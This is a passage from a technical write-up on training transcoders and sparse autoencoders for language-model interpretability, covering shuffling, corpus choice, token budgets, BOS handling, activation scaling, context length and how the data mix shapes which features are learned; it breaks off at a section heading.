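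However, in the most detailed comparison, three SAEs trained without shuffling seemed better than three comparable shuffled ones. Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, trained them on the MLP of a one-layer model with 128-token texts and batches of 4,096. He normally used a shuffled buffer of 524,288 tokens and expected training to get much worse without the shuffling. The three unshuffled SAEs were all on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other run beat them on both L0 and the share of the model's performance they preserved.

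This is weak evidence against shuffling. Conmy stopped many of the runs early, used a small test set and described the post as quickly written. Most runs used no more than about 245 million tokens. An early result on another model was ambiguous, though the effect didn't seem large in either direction. Conmy found the outcome very surprising and did not recommend giving up shuffling.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports in a footnote that shuffling its buffer of a million activations was important for a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The footnote contrasts this with Conmy's finding but doesn't say how much difference shuffling made.

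The two results may be compatible. At a correlation of 0.05, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens is equivalent to about 560 independent tokens with 128-token texts, but only 40 with 2,048-token texts. The correlation is probably also lower in a one-layer model, since it has only one attention layer to spread information between tokens. At 0.01, Conmy's unshuffled batches would have been equivalent to about 1,800 independent tokens, and shuffling could have at most roughly doubled that. If so, shuffling matters more for the larger models and longer contexts of recent transcoder work, but no experiment has varied context length and model size separately.

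*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared batches of 2 and 32 texts in end-to-end fine-tuning, which can't use shuffled activations. Each text was 1,024 tokens long, and fine-tuning ran for 25 million tokens. If activations within a text have a correlation of 0.05, a small batch is equivalent to 39 independent tokens and a large one to 628. Despite this sixteenfold difference, the differences on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, were minor and not significant.

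However, the smaller batches allowed sixteen times as many updates, which may have offset their noisier gradients. The SAEs had also already finished their main training, and neither setting used shuffled activations. The result is reassuring for short end-to-end fine-tuning of SAEs, and probably of transcoders, but it is weak evidence about training from scratch.

A direct test on transcoders would take only around 18 GPU-hours. It would compare whole texts, a rolling buffer, buckets and a full shuffle on GPT-2 small, each with three learning rates and three seeds, for a total of 36 runs of about half an hour. The test would vary the learning rate because unshuffled training may need a lower one. GPT-2 small can only read 1,024 tokens at once, so the result might understate the problem for larger models with longer contexts.

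Until someone runs such a test, a rolling buffer is a sensible default for per-layer transcoders, since it takes only a few tens of gigabytes of memory and may avoid a loss of quality. The choice is harder for CLTs that stream without a buffer, as in EleutherAI's clt-training, but they can still use more texts in each batch. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes batches of 64 complete sequences of 2,048 tokens. At a correlation of 0.05, such a batch is equivalent to about 1,270 independent tokens, which is far more than four short texts provide but less than 1% of the 131,072 tokens in the batch.

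## Choosing the corpus, the number of tokens and the tokens to drop

Shuffling spreads each text over many batches, but it doesn't add text that the corpus lacks. If the corpus contains no Korean, training doesn't push the transcoder to learn features for Korean, even if the language model handles Korean well. For a given corpus, the number of training tokens determines how many examples of each rare pattern the transcoder gets. Researchers also drop a few tokens whose activations are so large that they would dominate training.

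### What the corpus determines

The corpus determines which subjects and languages a transcoder is trained on and how often each appears. Frequency matters because a transcoder has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for what is common in the data.

Public corpora differ in their sources and languages. OpenWebText is a recreation of GPT-2's training data, made from English web pages linked on Reddit. FineWeb is filtered English text from a much broader crawl of the web, and RedPajama-V2 is web text in five European languages. The Pile combines web pages with code, scientific papers, books and other sources.

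Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope SAEs on different kinds of text by inserting them into Gemma 2 and measuring how much the model's loss rose on several parts of The Pile, a different dataset from the one used in training. The SAEs did best on a collection of formulaic maths problems and worst on Europarl, which contains multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspect that Europarl was hard because the training text was mostly English. That is plausible, but Gemma 2 was also trained on less text in other languages, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the SAEs' corpus. The same test would work on transcoders, and it takes little compute to find the kinds of text they handle poorly.

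Quality filters remove spam, menus and automatically generated pages. Filtering frees features that might otherwise represent cookie notices, but it probably makes the transcoder less accurate on messy text.

A page that appears 1,000 times in the corpus has 1,000 times the weight in training, so the transcoder may learn a feature for that one page. Duplicates also add little information. If the number of unique activations is what matters, as Koriagin and colleagues found for SAEs, 10 billion tokens with 30% duplicates may be only as useful as about 7 billion unique tokens. If copies of a page end up in both the training and the test text, the measured FVU will also be too low.

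### What researchers have used

Recent releases were trained on between 100 million and 16 billion tokens. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to look for signs of faulty reasoning. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 small. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with transcoders from *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding circuits (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

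| Model | Transcoder | Corpus | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Per-layer, 24,576 features | OpenWebText | 60 million |
| GPT-2 small | CLT, 49,152 features per layer | FineWeb | 100 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT, 65,536 features per layer | OpenWebText | 307 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer, 16,384 features | Gemma 1's pretraining distribution | 4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Per-layer, 131,072 features | Subset of RedPajama-V2 | 10 billion, read four times |
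| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | CLT, largest run | Pretraining data | About 3 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, largest run | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | About 16 billion |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer, 163,840 features | Not given | Not given |

Hanna and Ameisen describe the Qwen3 transcoders' width, activation function and recording point, but not their training text. A missing feature is therefore hard to interpret. If a researcher finds no Qwen3 feature for some legal concept, the model may not represent the concept, or the corpus may have contained too few legal texts.

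Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on OpenWebText. That corpus closely matches GPT-2's training data, but Llama-3.2-1B was trained on a much broader mix that includes code and several languages. The CLT's FVU may therefore be higher on a Python file or a Spanish article than the roughly 0.25 they report.

### Matching the model's pretraining data

The main argument for using the model's own pretraining data is that the model learned its internal features from that text. If the corpus contains the same subjects in the same proportions, the transcoder should have a chance to find most of those features. With text that the model never learned to handle, the transcoder could use up some of its own features on activations that rarely occur in practice.

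A mismatch between the transcoder's training text and the language model's does less harm than mislabelled data would, because the MLP layer's output is the correct target by definition, even when the text is unusual. The mismatch does affect how well the transcoder learns to imitate the layer on different inputs, and a researcher might want that effect. For example, a transcoder for studying code can reasonably be trained on a higher proportion of code than the language model was.

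Matching the corpus to the pretraining data also reproduces any imbalance in that data. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on a closely matched corpus but still did badly on Europarl, because text that is rare in pretraining is also rare in a matched corpus.

Researchers can train transcoders for the Pythia models on the same corpus as the models themselves, because EleutherAI trained Pythia on The Pile. Developers can also match the corpus for their own models, although Lieberum and colleagues used Gemma 1's pretraining distribution for Gemma 2, which is probably similar to Gemma 2's own. Anthropic trained the CLTs for its 18-layer model, which had no fine-tuning, only on pretraining data.

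Meta has not released the training data for its Llama models, so outsiders who train transcoders on them need a substitute. The simplest is a large public web corpus. If the developer has published the rough shares of code, mathematics and non-English text in its data, researchers can combine public datasets in the same proportions. They can also have the model generate the text used to train the transcoder.

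### Training on text the model writes

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this last option on SAEs. They prompted each language model with only the beginning-of-sequence token and sampled text from it. The idea is that this text should follow the distribution the model learned, even if the original data is secret. They generated roughly 100 million tokens for most models and trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations.

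To compare corpora, they trained two SAEs on each one with different random seeds and measured how many features the two had in common:

1. Compare the decoder vectors of every feature in one SAE with those in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Count a pair as shared if its similarity is at least 0.7, and divide by the number of features in one SAE.

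They first compared the models' own text with instruction datasets, which contain tasks and answers, using Pythia base models that had no instruction training. For Pythia-2.8B, SAEs shared 29.1% of features when trained on the model's own text, about 22% when trained on either of two instruction datasets, and 12.8% when trained on the third, FLAN. For Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text and the first two instruction datasets all gave 71.3% to 71.5%, and only FLAN was clearly worse, at 61.1%.

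Swapping the two models' texts also reduced the overlap, even though the models had the same training data. SAEs for Pythia-2.8B shared 22.9% of features when trained on text from the 1.4B model, and SAEs for Pythia-1.4B shared 68.9% when trained on text from the 2.8B model. This is the best evidence in the paper for matching the text closely to the model, though each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs.

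Ordinary web text did at least as well as the models' own text in most cases.

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

Cho and colleagues state that the models' own text gave less overlap than either web corpus for every model, but in their figures, GPT-2's own text gave slightly more overlap than FineWeb. They conclude that web corpora are diverse enough to cover what these models learned. The generated text may also have lacked variety. For Gemma 2B, the distribution of first words in the generated texts differed considerably from the model's predictions (a KL divergence of 2.24), so the sampling may not have followed the model's distribution closely.

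Agreement between seeds is also a limited measure of quality. Training on simple children's stories might produce features that are very stable across seeds but leave out most of what the model has learned.

Generated text did better in the paper's other tests. Cho and colleagues fed the models random tokens and called a feature "fake" if it was active on more than 10% of them. SAEs trained on generated text had a lower share of fake features in five of seven models. But a language model might represent the fact that a text is gibberish, and a real SAE feature for that could be labelled fake. Cho and colleagues also report that simple classifiers using SAE features or reconstructions did better when the SAEs were trained on generated text than on web text.

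These experiments support avoiding narrow or unfamiliar corpora and suggest that a broad public web corpus is an adequate substitute for secret data. Cho and colleagues tested only SAEs, but both conclusions should carry over to transcoders, because the input text affects which features are useful in the same way for both. Generating text is also slow, since the model produces one token at a time. That is manageable for 100 million tokens but takes a lot of compute for 10 billion.

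### How many tokens are enough

Wider transcoders need more tokens, but published recipes differ in how many more. Anthropic increases the number of training steps slightly less than proportionally to the number of features, and describes this as a rough best guess. If steps grew as the number of features to the power of 0.9, for example, going from 300,000 features to 30 million (the range of its CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku) would take about 63 times as many steps.

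The number of tokens in Gemma Scope grows much more slowly with the number of features. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 features, 8 billion for widths from 32,768 to 524,288, and 16 billion for about a million. They used four times as many tokens for 64 times as many features, so the number of tokens grew as the cube root of the number of features. If it had grown as the 0.9 power, the million-feature SAEs would have needed about 170 billion tokens.

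Training runs can also be compared by tokens per feature, counting the features in all layers. Goodfire used about 170, Draye and colleagues about 290 for Llama, and Anthropic about 530 for its largest CLT. The per-layer transcoders were trained on far more, about 2,400 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 9,400 for Gemma 2 2B. By this measure, the small open CLTs don't look badly undertrained next to Anthropic's.

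However, the ratio doesn't show how many examples of a rare concept the transcoder trains on. If a concept comes up on one token in 10 million, a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 1,000 examples, Draye and colleagues' 307 million tokens contain about 31, and the 60 million used for the earliest transcoders contain about 6. Repeating the corpus doesn't add new examples. Zhao and colleagues trained for four epochs (full passes over the data), so their transcoders would have trained on the same 1,000 examples four times.

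A researcher can therefore choose the corpus size by estimating how often the rarest concept they care about appears. If general text contains far too few examples, adding text on that subject is more efficient than enlarging the whole corpus.

The SAEs in *FaithfulSAE* may have been trained on too few tokens. Cho and colleagues used 100 million tokens for most models and 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B, where two SAEs shared only about a tenth of their features. Longer training made Yeung's SAEs agree more across seeds and might do the same for the larger models in *FaithfulSAE*, though model size could also explain the low overlap.

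### Why a flat loss is weak evidence

Zhao and colleagues report that their training loss generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096, which they interpret as efficient convergence. They don't say whether the batch size counts tokens or sequences, so it's unclear how much text those steps covered.

In either case, a flat loss doesn't show that the transcoder has learned rare features, because they hardly affect the average error. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million, and that on those tokens it removes an error worth 5% of the typical variance of the MLP output. Learning it lowers the FVU by

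$$10^{-7} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Learning 10,000 such rare features lowers the FVU by 0.00005. An FVU of 0.25 would fall to 0.24995, a change too small to distinguish from the noise between batches. The loss curve could therefore look flat while a transcoder learned rare features for most of its training.

The loss is even harder to interpret when the sparsity penalty changes during training. In Draye and colleagues' run on GPT-2, the explained variance (one minus the FVU) peaked early and then fell as the penalty increased, while L0 fell about a thousandfold. Stopping at the peak would have given a more accurate CLT, but one with far too many active features. The transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct avoid this problem because TopK allows at most 128 active features per token from the start.

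Some training methods can also interfere with rare features. Zhao and colleagues treated a feature as dead if it hadn't been active in the last 10 million tokens, and used an extra loss term to revive it. A useful feature that is active on one token in 10 million, independently of other tokens, has a

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx 37\%$$

chance of staying inactive for that long. The extra term may then push it towards some other use. Rare concepts usually appear several times in one text and then not at all for a long time, which makes long gaps more likely. A window of 100 million tokens would reduce the chance to less than 0.01% under the same assumption, but truly dead features would take longer to recover.

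A more direct check is to measure the error separately on text about rare subjects, or to compare the features in two versions of the transcoder saved at different points in training. If many features are still changing, training isn't finished, regardless of the average loss.

### Dropping the first token

The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker often has far larger activations than other tokens. The usual explanation is that the attention weights of each head (one of several attention units in a layer) must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. In many models, such heads attend mostly to the first token. A few enormous values in its vector make it easy to find, and the heads copy almost no information from it.

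The transcoder also learns almost nothing from the marker. No tokens come before it, so its activations are the same in every text, and each sequence adds another copy of the same training pair.

Those copies can still dominate the loss. Suppose the MLP output for BOS is 100 times as long as a typical one, and that each sequence has 1,024 tokens. Its squared length is 10,000 times as large, so this one token accounts for

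$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 1{,}023} \approx 91\%$$

of the total squared length of the targets. The FVU becomes misleading as well. A transcoder that predicts the BOS output perfectly and explains half of the variance on all other tokens would have an FVU of about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues removed BOS activations because they found them "detrimental to stable transcoder training". They don't say why, but the large size of these activations is a likely cause. In one passage, they say their transcoders predict the residual stream after the MLP layer from the residual stream before it, but elsewhere they describe the usual target, the MLP output. If the first description is literally correct, both the input and the target would contain the large BOS values at most layers. Lieberum and colleagues recorded the input after the norm, which limits its size, but the MLP output can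 still be extreme in the layers that create the large values.

The pipeline should drop only the BOS activations and keep the BOS token in the text. Zhao and colleagues did this because the other tokens need to attend to BOS. Without it, the first ordinary word would probably take over its role and develop the same extreme values.

Lieberum and colleagues left out special tokens when both training and evaluating their SAEs. FVU figures aren't comparable between papers that treat BOS differently. For SAEs on a chat-tuned model, Lieberum and colleagues also excluded the fixed text that opens a user's turn, because its tokens have much larger activations and are the same in every document.

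A transcoder that was not trained on the BOS token produces unreliable output at that position. When researchers insert the transcoder into the language model, they should keep the original MLP output there.

### Scaling inputs and targets

For their SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues divided the remaining activations at each site by a constant to give them a mean squared length of 1. This lets the same sparsity penalty and other settings work at many sites.

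For a transcoder, the inputs and targets can have very different sizes. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP input by rescaling each vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels, and multiplying each channel by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved the gains into the MLP's weights, which leaves the MLP's output unchanged. For Gemma 2 2B, the recorded inputs then all have length $\sqrt{2{,}304} = 48$, and Lieberum and colleagues divided both inputs and targets by 48. Anyone using these transcoders has to load Gemma with the gains moved in the same way, or the inputs won't match those used in training.

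Using the same constant $C$ on both sides makes it easy to remove the scaling after training. The transcoder can then work directly on the model's activations:

$$z = \text{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + C\,b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + C\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\theta$ contains the thresholds learned during training. Only the thresholds and biases change, and the weight matrices stay the same.

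The disadvantage is that only the inputs have a length of 1. If the scaled targets have a typical length of 0.5 in one layer and 2 in another, the same FVU corresponds to a squared error 16 times as large in the second layer. The same sparsity penalty is then 16 times weaker relative to the error, so the second transcoder will probably have more active features. Dividing the targets by their own constant would fix this, but to remove the scaling afterwards, the researcher would also have to multiply the decoder by the ratio of the two constants.

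Scaling matters more for a CLT because its loss adds up the errors from all layers. Without scaling, a layer whose outputs are ten times as long as another's would count 100 times as much, and the CLT would learn mainly to predict that layer. Draye and colleagues scale activations to a length of roughly 1 by dividing them by a factor estimated from the first few batches. Those batches need to be representative, because the factor would be wrong for the whole run if they came from an unshuffled part of the corpus or included BOS.

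Dividing each target by its own length doesn't suit transcoders, although it would make all tokens count equally. An SAE can measure the length of its input and restore that length in its output. A transcoder that replaces the MLP layer doesn't have the true output to measure, so it has to learn how long each output should be.

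## Context length and token position

The length of the texts used to collect a transcoder's training data matters because attention has already mixed earlier tokens into the MLP input. The transcoder trains on single input-output pairs, and the MLP layer it imitates applies the same function to each token position separately, but that layer receives different inputs late in a text than it does early on.

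Suppose a story introduces a ferry captain called Marta and mentions "the captain" again 900 tokens later. If the model processes the whole story at once, attention can add information about Marta to the vector for "captain". But if the pipeline cuts the story into 128-token pieces, the two mentions fall in different pieces, so the MLP input at the later "captain" lacks that information.

Context length affects which features a transcoder learns, because it has a limited number of features and learns them from its training inputs. For example, a feature that detects a phrase repeated from 500 tokens earlier would never activate on 128-token texts, so training on them can't produce it.

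Many transcoder features depend on context. In a blind comparison on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, and only 6 of those seemed to respond to a single token regardless of the surrounding text. For an SAE trained on the inputs of the same MLP layer, 16 of the 38 interpretable features seemed to do so. The comparison doesn't show how far back the relevant text was, and the features could have depended on just the previous few words.

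### Which positions the transcoder trains on

If the pipeline keeps every token, each position from 1 to the context length $L$ supplies the same number of training vectors. With 128-token sequences, no training vector comes from a token with more than 127 tokens before it.

| Context length | Average number of earlier tokens | Fewer than 10 earlier tokens | At least 128 earlier tokens | At least 1,024 earlier tokens |
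| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 64 | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1.0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |

Dunefsky and colleagues used contexts of 128 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues used about 2,000. Short contexts are still used. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes transcoders trained on batches of 256 sequences of 128 tokens each. Draye and colleagues' table of training settings for their two CLTs lists the number of tokens and the batch size, but not the sequence length.

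One reason to prefer short contexts is that they can make the training data more varied. If the pipeline takes one sequence from each text, a budget of 1 billion tokens covers 7.8 million texts at a length of 128, 977,000 at 1,024 and 122,000 at 8,192. A topic that comes up in one text in 100,000 would then appear in about 78, 10 or 1 of those texts, respectively. The expected number of tokens on the topic is about 10,000 in each case, but at a length of 8,192 they would probably come from only one or two texts, and there is a 30% chance of missing the topic altogether.

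### Cutting and packing texts

Texts rarely match the context length exactly. The simplest way to handle long ones is truncation, which keeps the beginning of each text and discards the rest. The training data then over-represents what comes at the beginning, such as titles and introductions, or licence notices and import statements in code. A feature for the reference list at the end of a paper would get few examples.

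The alternative is to cut each text into consecutive pieces and use them all. Shorter contexts then no longer increase the variety of texts. If texts average 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens covers about a million texts whether the pieces are 128 or 512 tokens long. Every piece after the first starts partway through the text, often mid-sentence, and the model processes it without the earlier text.

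A 1,000-token text leaves 88% of an 8,192-token sequence to fill with padding. Most pipelines avoid this by packing several texts into one sequence, with a separator token between them.

Tokens in a packed sequence can attend to earlier texts unless an attention mask restricts each token to its own text. Without the mask, the MLP inputs for a recipe may contain information from an unrelated news article. When 1,000-token texts are packed into 8,192-token sequences, 87.5% of tokens have at least 1,024 tokens before them, but most of those earlier tokens belong to other texts. With the mask, each token can attend to at most 999 earlier tokens.

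Packing short texts together therefore doesn't produce long-context training data. Such data requires long documents, such as books, papers and large code files, and adding more of them changes the mix of subjects in the corpus as well as the token positions.

Whether to use the mask depends on how the developer pretrained the language model and how researchers will use the transcoder. Pretraining on packed texts without a mask trains a model to ignore unrelated text. But researchers usually analyse one text at a time, which is closer to the masked setting. With a mask, the code should also restart the position numbers at each text. If every text begins with its own BOS marker, the pipeline has to drop all those positions, not just the one at the start of the sequence.

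### What longer contexts cost

Comparing a token with $t$ tokens takes about $2dt$ FLOPs per layer, where $d$ is the combined width of the attention heads, and taking the weighted sum of their value vectors takes another $2dt$. In a sequence of length $L$, the average $t$ is about $L/2$, so attention uses about $2dL$ FLOPs per token in each layer, or $2dL^2$ for the whole sequence. This is the quadratic growth that people associate with long contexts. For a fixed budget of tokens, though, attention compute grows only linearly with $L$ and is small for short contexts.

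Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096. Its other computation takes about 16 billion FLOPs per token.

| Context length | Attention cost (billion FLOPs per token) | Full forward pass, relative to length 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| 8,192 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 131,072 | 34 | 3.1 |

Going from 128 to 8,192 tokens thus adds about 13% to the compute for the forward pass. That is hardly noticeable for a CLT, where the forward pass is around 1% of the training compute, and tolerable for a narrow per-layer transcoder. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the added compute becomes a serious concern.

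Shuffling may be the larger problem at a context length of 8,192 tokens, because a buffer of a million activations holds only about 122 full-length texts, and activations from the same text are correlated.

### Error by token position

Lieberum and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error of their SAEs changes over a sequence. They plotted it for SAEs with 131,000 features in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. In all three kinds of SAE, the error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that the curves differed:

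- For MLP outputs, the error peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For attention outputs, it kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the residual stream, it also kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

Other models, layers, widths and sparsity settings gave similar curves. The effect on the language model's loss was too noisy to measure well, although it also seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens.

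Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful for tracking connections across long stretches of text, so its output becomes more complicated as the context grows. They also speculate that MLP layers do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short sequences of words, which needs only a few earlier tokens.

If they are right, that is encouraging for transcoders trained on short contexts. A transcoder's target is the MLP output, so its error might also change little after the first ten tokens or so. But Lieberum and colleagues didn't plot their transcoders' error by position. An SAE on MLP outputs receives the output itself, while a transcoder must predict it from the MLP input, which includes everything that attention has added. The transcoder's encoder may therefore perform worse at late positions than the SAE's.

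The near-zero error at the start is also less impressive than it looks. The first token after BOS has no other context, so its activation can take at most one value per vocabulary token. With so little variation, a small absolute error could still be a large share of the variance. Dividing the error at each position by the variance at that position would give a fairer curve.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rose steadily with token position in two language models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary, and they estimated it at each position using activations from many texts. They also found that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in directions spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Some overlap is inevitable because 500 directions are a sizeable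 fraction of the few thousand available, but the measured overlap was well above that of their comparison signal.

They argue that this conflicts with the way SAEs enforce sparsity. The training loss applies the same sparsity rule at every position, as if every token needed about the same number of features. If late tokens contain more information than the allowed number of features can express, the SAE may switch between different sets of features for nearly identical activations. An ordinary transcoder's loss has the same form, so the argument should apply to transcoders too. TopK sets the same limit for every token, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more features where more are needed.

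It is less clear how much this matters for MLP layers. Growing intrinsic dimension is consistent with the rising error for the residual stream and attention outputs, but not with the slight decline in error for MLP outputs. Perhaps information accumulates in the residual stream while each MLP layer uses only a small, mostly local part of it.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that nearby text matters. Adding a correction based on the SAE's feature activations from a few tokens earlier removed part of its reconstruction error. The benefit shrank as the distance grew and disappeared when the earlier activations came from a different document. This shows that SAEs miss some information that carries over from token to token, but the result is an average over all tokens, so it is weak evidence about rare features that depend on distant text.

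### Training at one length and testing at another

The curves above don't show what happens beyond the training length. Researchers have tested this directly for SAEs on two small models, and the results conflict sharply.

A public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, trained on OpenWebText in 128-token contexts, performed poorly in longer contexts. Researchers ran them on 100,000 tokens of the same corpus in 1,024-token contexts. Error and L0 looked normal up to position 128 and then rose steeply, especially in the early layers. In some later layers, they stayed normal until about position 200. On a reading test with 20-sentence passages, inserting one early-layer SAE cut GPT-2's accuracy from 41.9% to about zero, while later-layer SAEs preserved roughly two-thirds of it.

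An SAE for the residual stream of Pythia-70M showed no such break, although it had also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens.

The difference is most likely due to how the two models represent position. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the residual stream for each position, and the SAEs weren't trained on activations containing the vectors for positions 129 to 1,024. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention computation and add nothing directly to the residual stream. However, the Pythia training sequences also varied in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding. In GPT-2's later layers, the position vectors are only a small part of the residual stream, so they may not explain the whole failure there.

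Transcoders for GPT-2 small probably have the same problem, because their inputs contain the unfamiliar position vectors, which could activate the wrong features. The problem may be less severe than for SAEs on the residual stream, because an SAE also has to reproduce those vectors, while a transcoder only has to predict the MLP output. Anyone who uses Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders on texts longer than 128 tokens should first check how the error varies with position. A sudden rise in error at the training length seems less likely in models with rotary embeddings, though the evidence comes from one small model.

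Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on transcoders or on long reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer. This gap matters for work on reasoning because about 90% of the tokens in a 10,000-token trace come after the last position in a 1,024-token training sequence.

### An experiment for transcoders

A fair test has to change the context without changing the text. Llama-3.2-1B would suit it, since it is small, uses rotary embeddings and can read long contexts:

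1. Collect about 122,000 documents of at least 8,192 tokens and keep the first 8,192 tokens of each, for a total of 1 billion.
2. Run the model on them three times, cut into pieces of 128, 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. The three sets of activations then cover exactly the same tokens.
3. Train a transcoder with 65,536 features on the middle layer for each set, using the same token order, and repeat with three seeds.
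4. Test all nine on new documents at the full 8,192 tokens. Report FVU, L0 and the increase in the model's loss for separate ranges of positions, and calculate each FVU with the variance of its own range.
5. Measure the error on the last 100 tokens of long reasoning traces, once with the whole trace as context and once with only the last 1,000 tokens.

The last step keeps the words the same, so it separates the effect of length from the effect of the unusual style of reasoning traces. Training and the forward passes would take about 13 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed.

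Rare long-range features barely affect average error, so the researcher should also count the features in the 8,192-token transcoders that have no close match in the 128-token ones, and compare that count with the number of unmatched features between transcoders that differ only in seed. If the two counts are about the same, short contexts are good enough for that layer. If the long-context transcoders have many more unmatched features, and those features respond to text hundreds of tokens back, transcoders trained on short contexts are missing part of what the MLP layer does.

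## How the mix of text decides which features are learned

Training tends to use a transcoder's limited number of features for whatever is common in the corpus. A short calculation shows how strong this effect should be, and experiments on SAEs and transcoders test parts of it.

### What a feature is worth

Suppose the loss includes a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature, as it does in Gemma Scope:

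$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of features active on a token. Now add one feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens. When it is active, it lowers the squared error by $g$ on average and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. It changes nothing on the other tokens, so it lowers the loss by

$$v = p\,(g - \lambda).$$

The size of $g$ depends on the other features. Let $r$ be the error they leave on a token, and let the new feature add $c\,d$ to the prediction, where $d$ is a vector of length 1. The squared error then falls by

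$$\|r\|^2 - \|r - c\,d\|^2 = 2c\,(r \cdot d) - c^2,$$

which is at most $(r \cdot d)^2$. If other features already cover the pattern, little of the remaining error points along $d$, and $g$ is small.

A feature with $g > \lambda$ lowers the loss no matter how rare it is. With unlimited features and unlimited data, a transcoder could therefore have a feature for every useful pattern in the corpus, whatever the mix of text. The mix matters because the number of features is limited and rare patterns provide few training examples.

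The formula differs slightly between designs. TopK has no $\lambda$, so the lost contribution of whatever a feature pushes out of the top $K$ takes the place of the penalty. In a CLT, $g$ adds up over all the layers the feature helps to predict, but the feature is penalized roughly once. This makes rare features more worth learning in early layers, which have more later layers to write to.

For an SAE, $g$ measures how much a feature helps reconstruct the input, while for a transcoder it measures how much the feature helps predict the MLP output. If the MLP input contains a concept that the layer ignores, an SAE trained on that input may learn a feature for it, but the feature would not help a transcoder predict the output. SAE results about which concepts get features should therefore carry over to transcoders only for concepts that the MLP layer responds to.

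### When code falls from 10% to 1% of the text

Suppose a transcoder has room for one more feature, and there are two candidates. The numbers are invented, with $\lambda = 1$.

- A feature for the start of function definitions would be active on 2% of code tokens and lower the error by 5 each time.
- The transcoder already has a feature for dates, which is active on 1% of the tokens outside code. A second date feature would let one handle historical dates and the other recent ones. Each date would still activate only one feature, so the split adds no penalty, and the better fit lowers the error by a further 0.4 per date.

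If code makes up a share $m$ of the corpus, the function feature is worth $0.02m \times (5 - 1) = 0.08m$, and the date split is worth $0.01(1-m) \times 0.4 = 0.004(1-m)$.

| Share of code | Value of the function feature | Value of the date split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0080 | 0.0036 |
| 4.8% | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.0040 |

When code makes up 10% of the training text, the function feature is worth more than twice as much as the split. At 1%, the split is worth five times as much as the function feature, so the transcoder probably won't learn the function feature. The language model still processes function definitions exactly as before, but the transcoder imitates it less accurately on code, and anyone looking for a function feature won't find one.

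A combination of existing features can also take a place that a new feature could have had. A single feature for "red car" can replace the separate features for "red" and "car" whenever the two appear together. This saves one penalty each time, even if it doesn't improve the prediction. If the combination occurs on 0.1% of tokens, its feature is worth 0.001, which is more than the function feature is worth at 1% code. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that wide SAEs learn such frequent combinations instead of new concepts, or at least in competition with them.

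Training adjusts random starting weights little by little rather than comparing candidate features and picking the best, so a valuable feature may never form if no feature starts out close to it. The formula predicts which features are likely to appear, but it can be wrong about any particular one.

### More tokens, more features or a different mix

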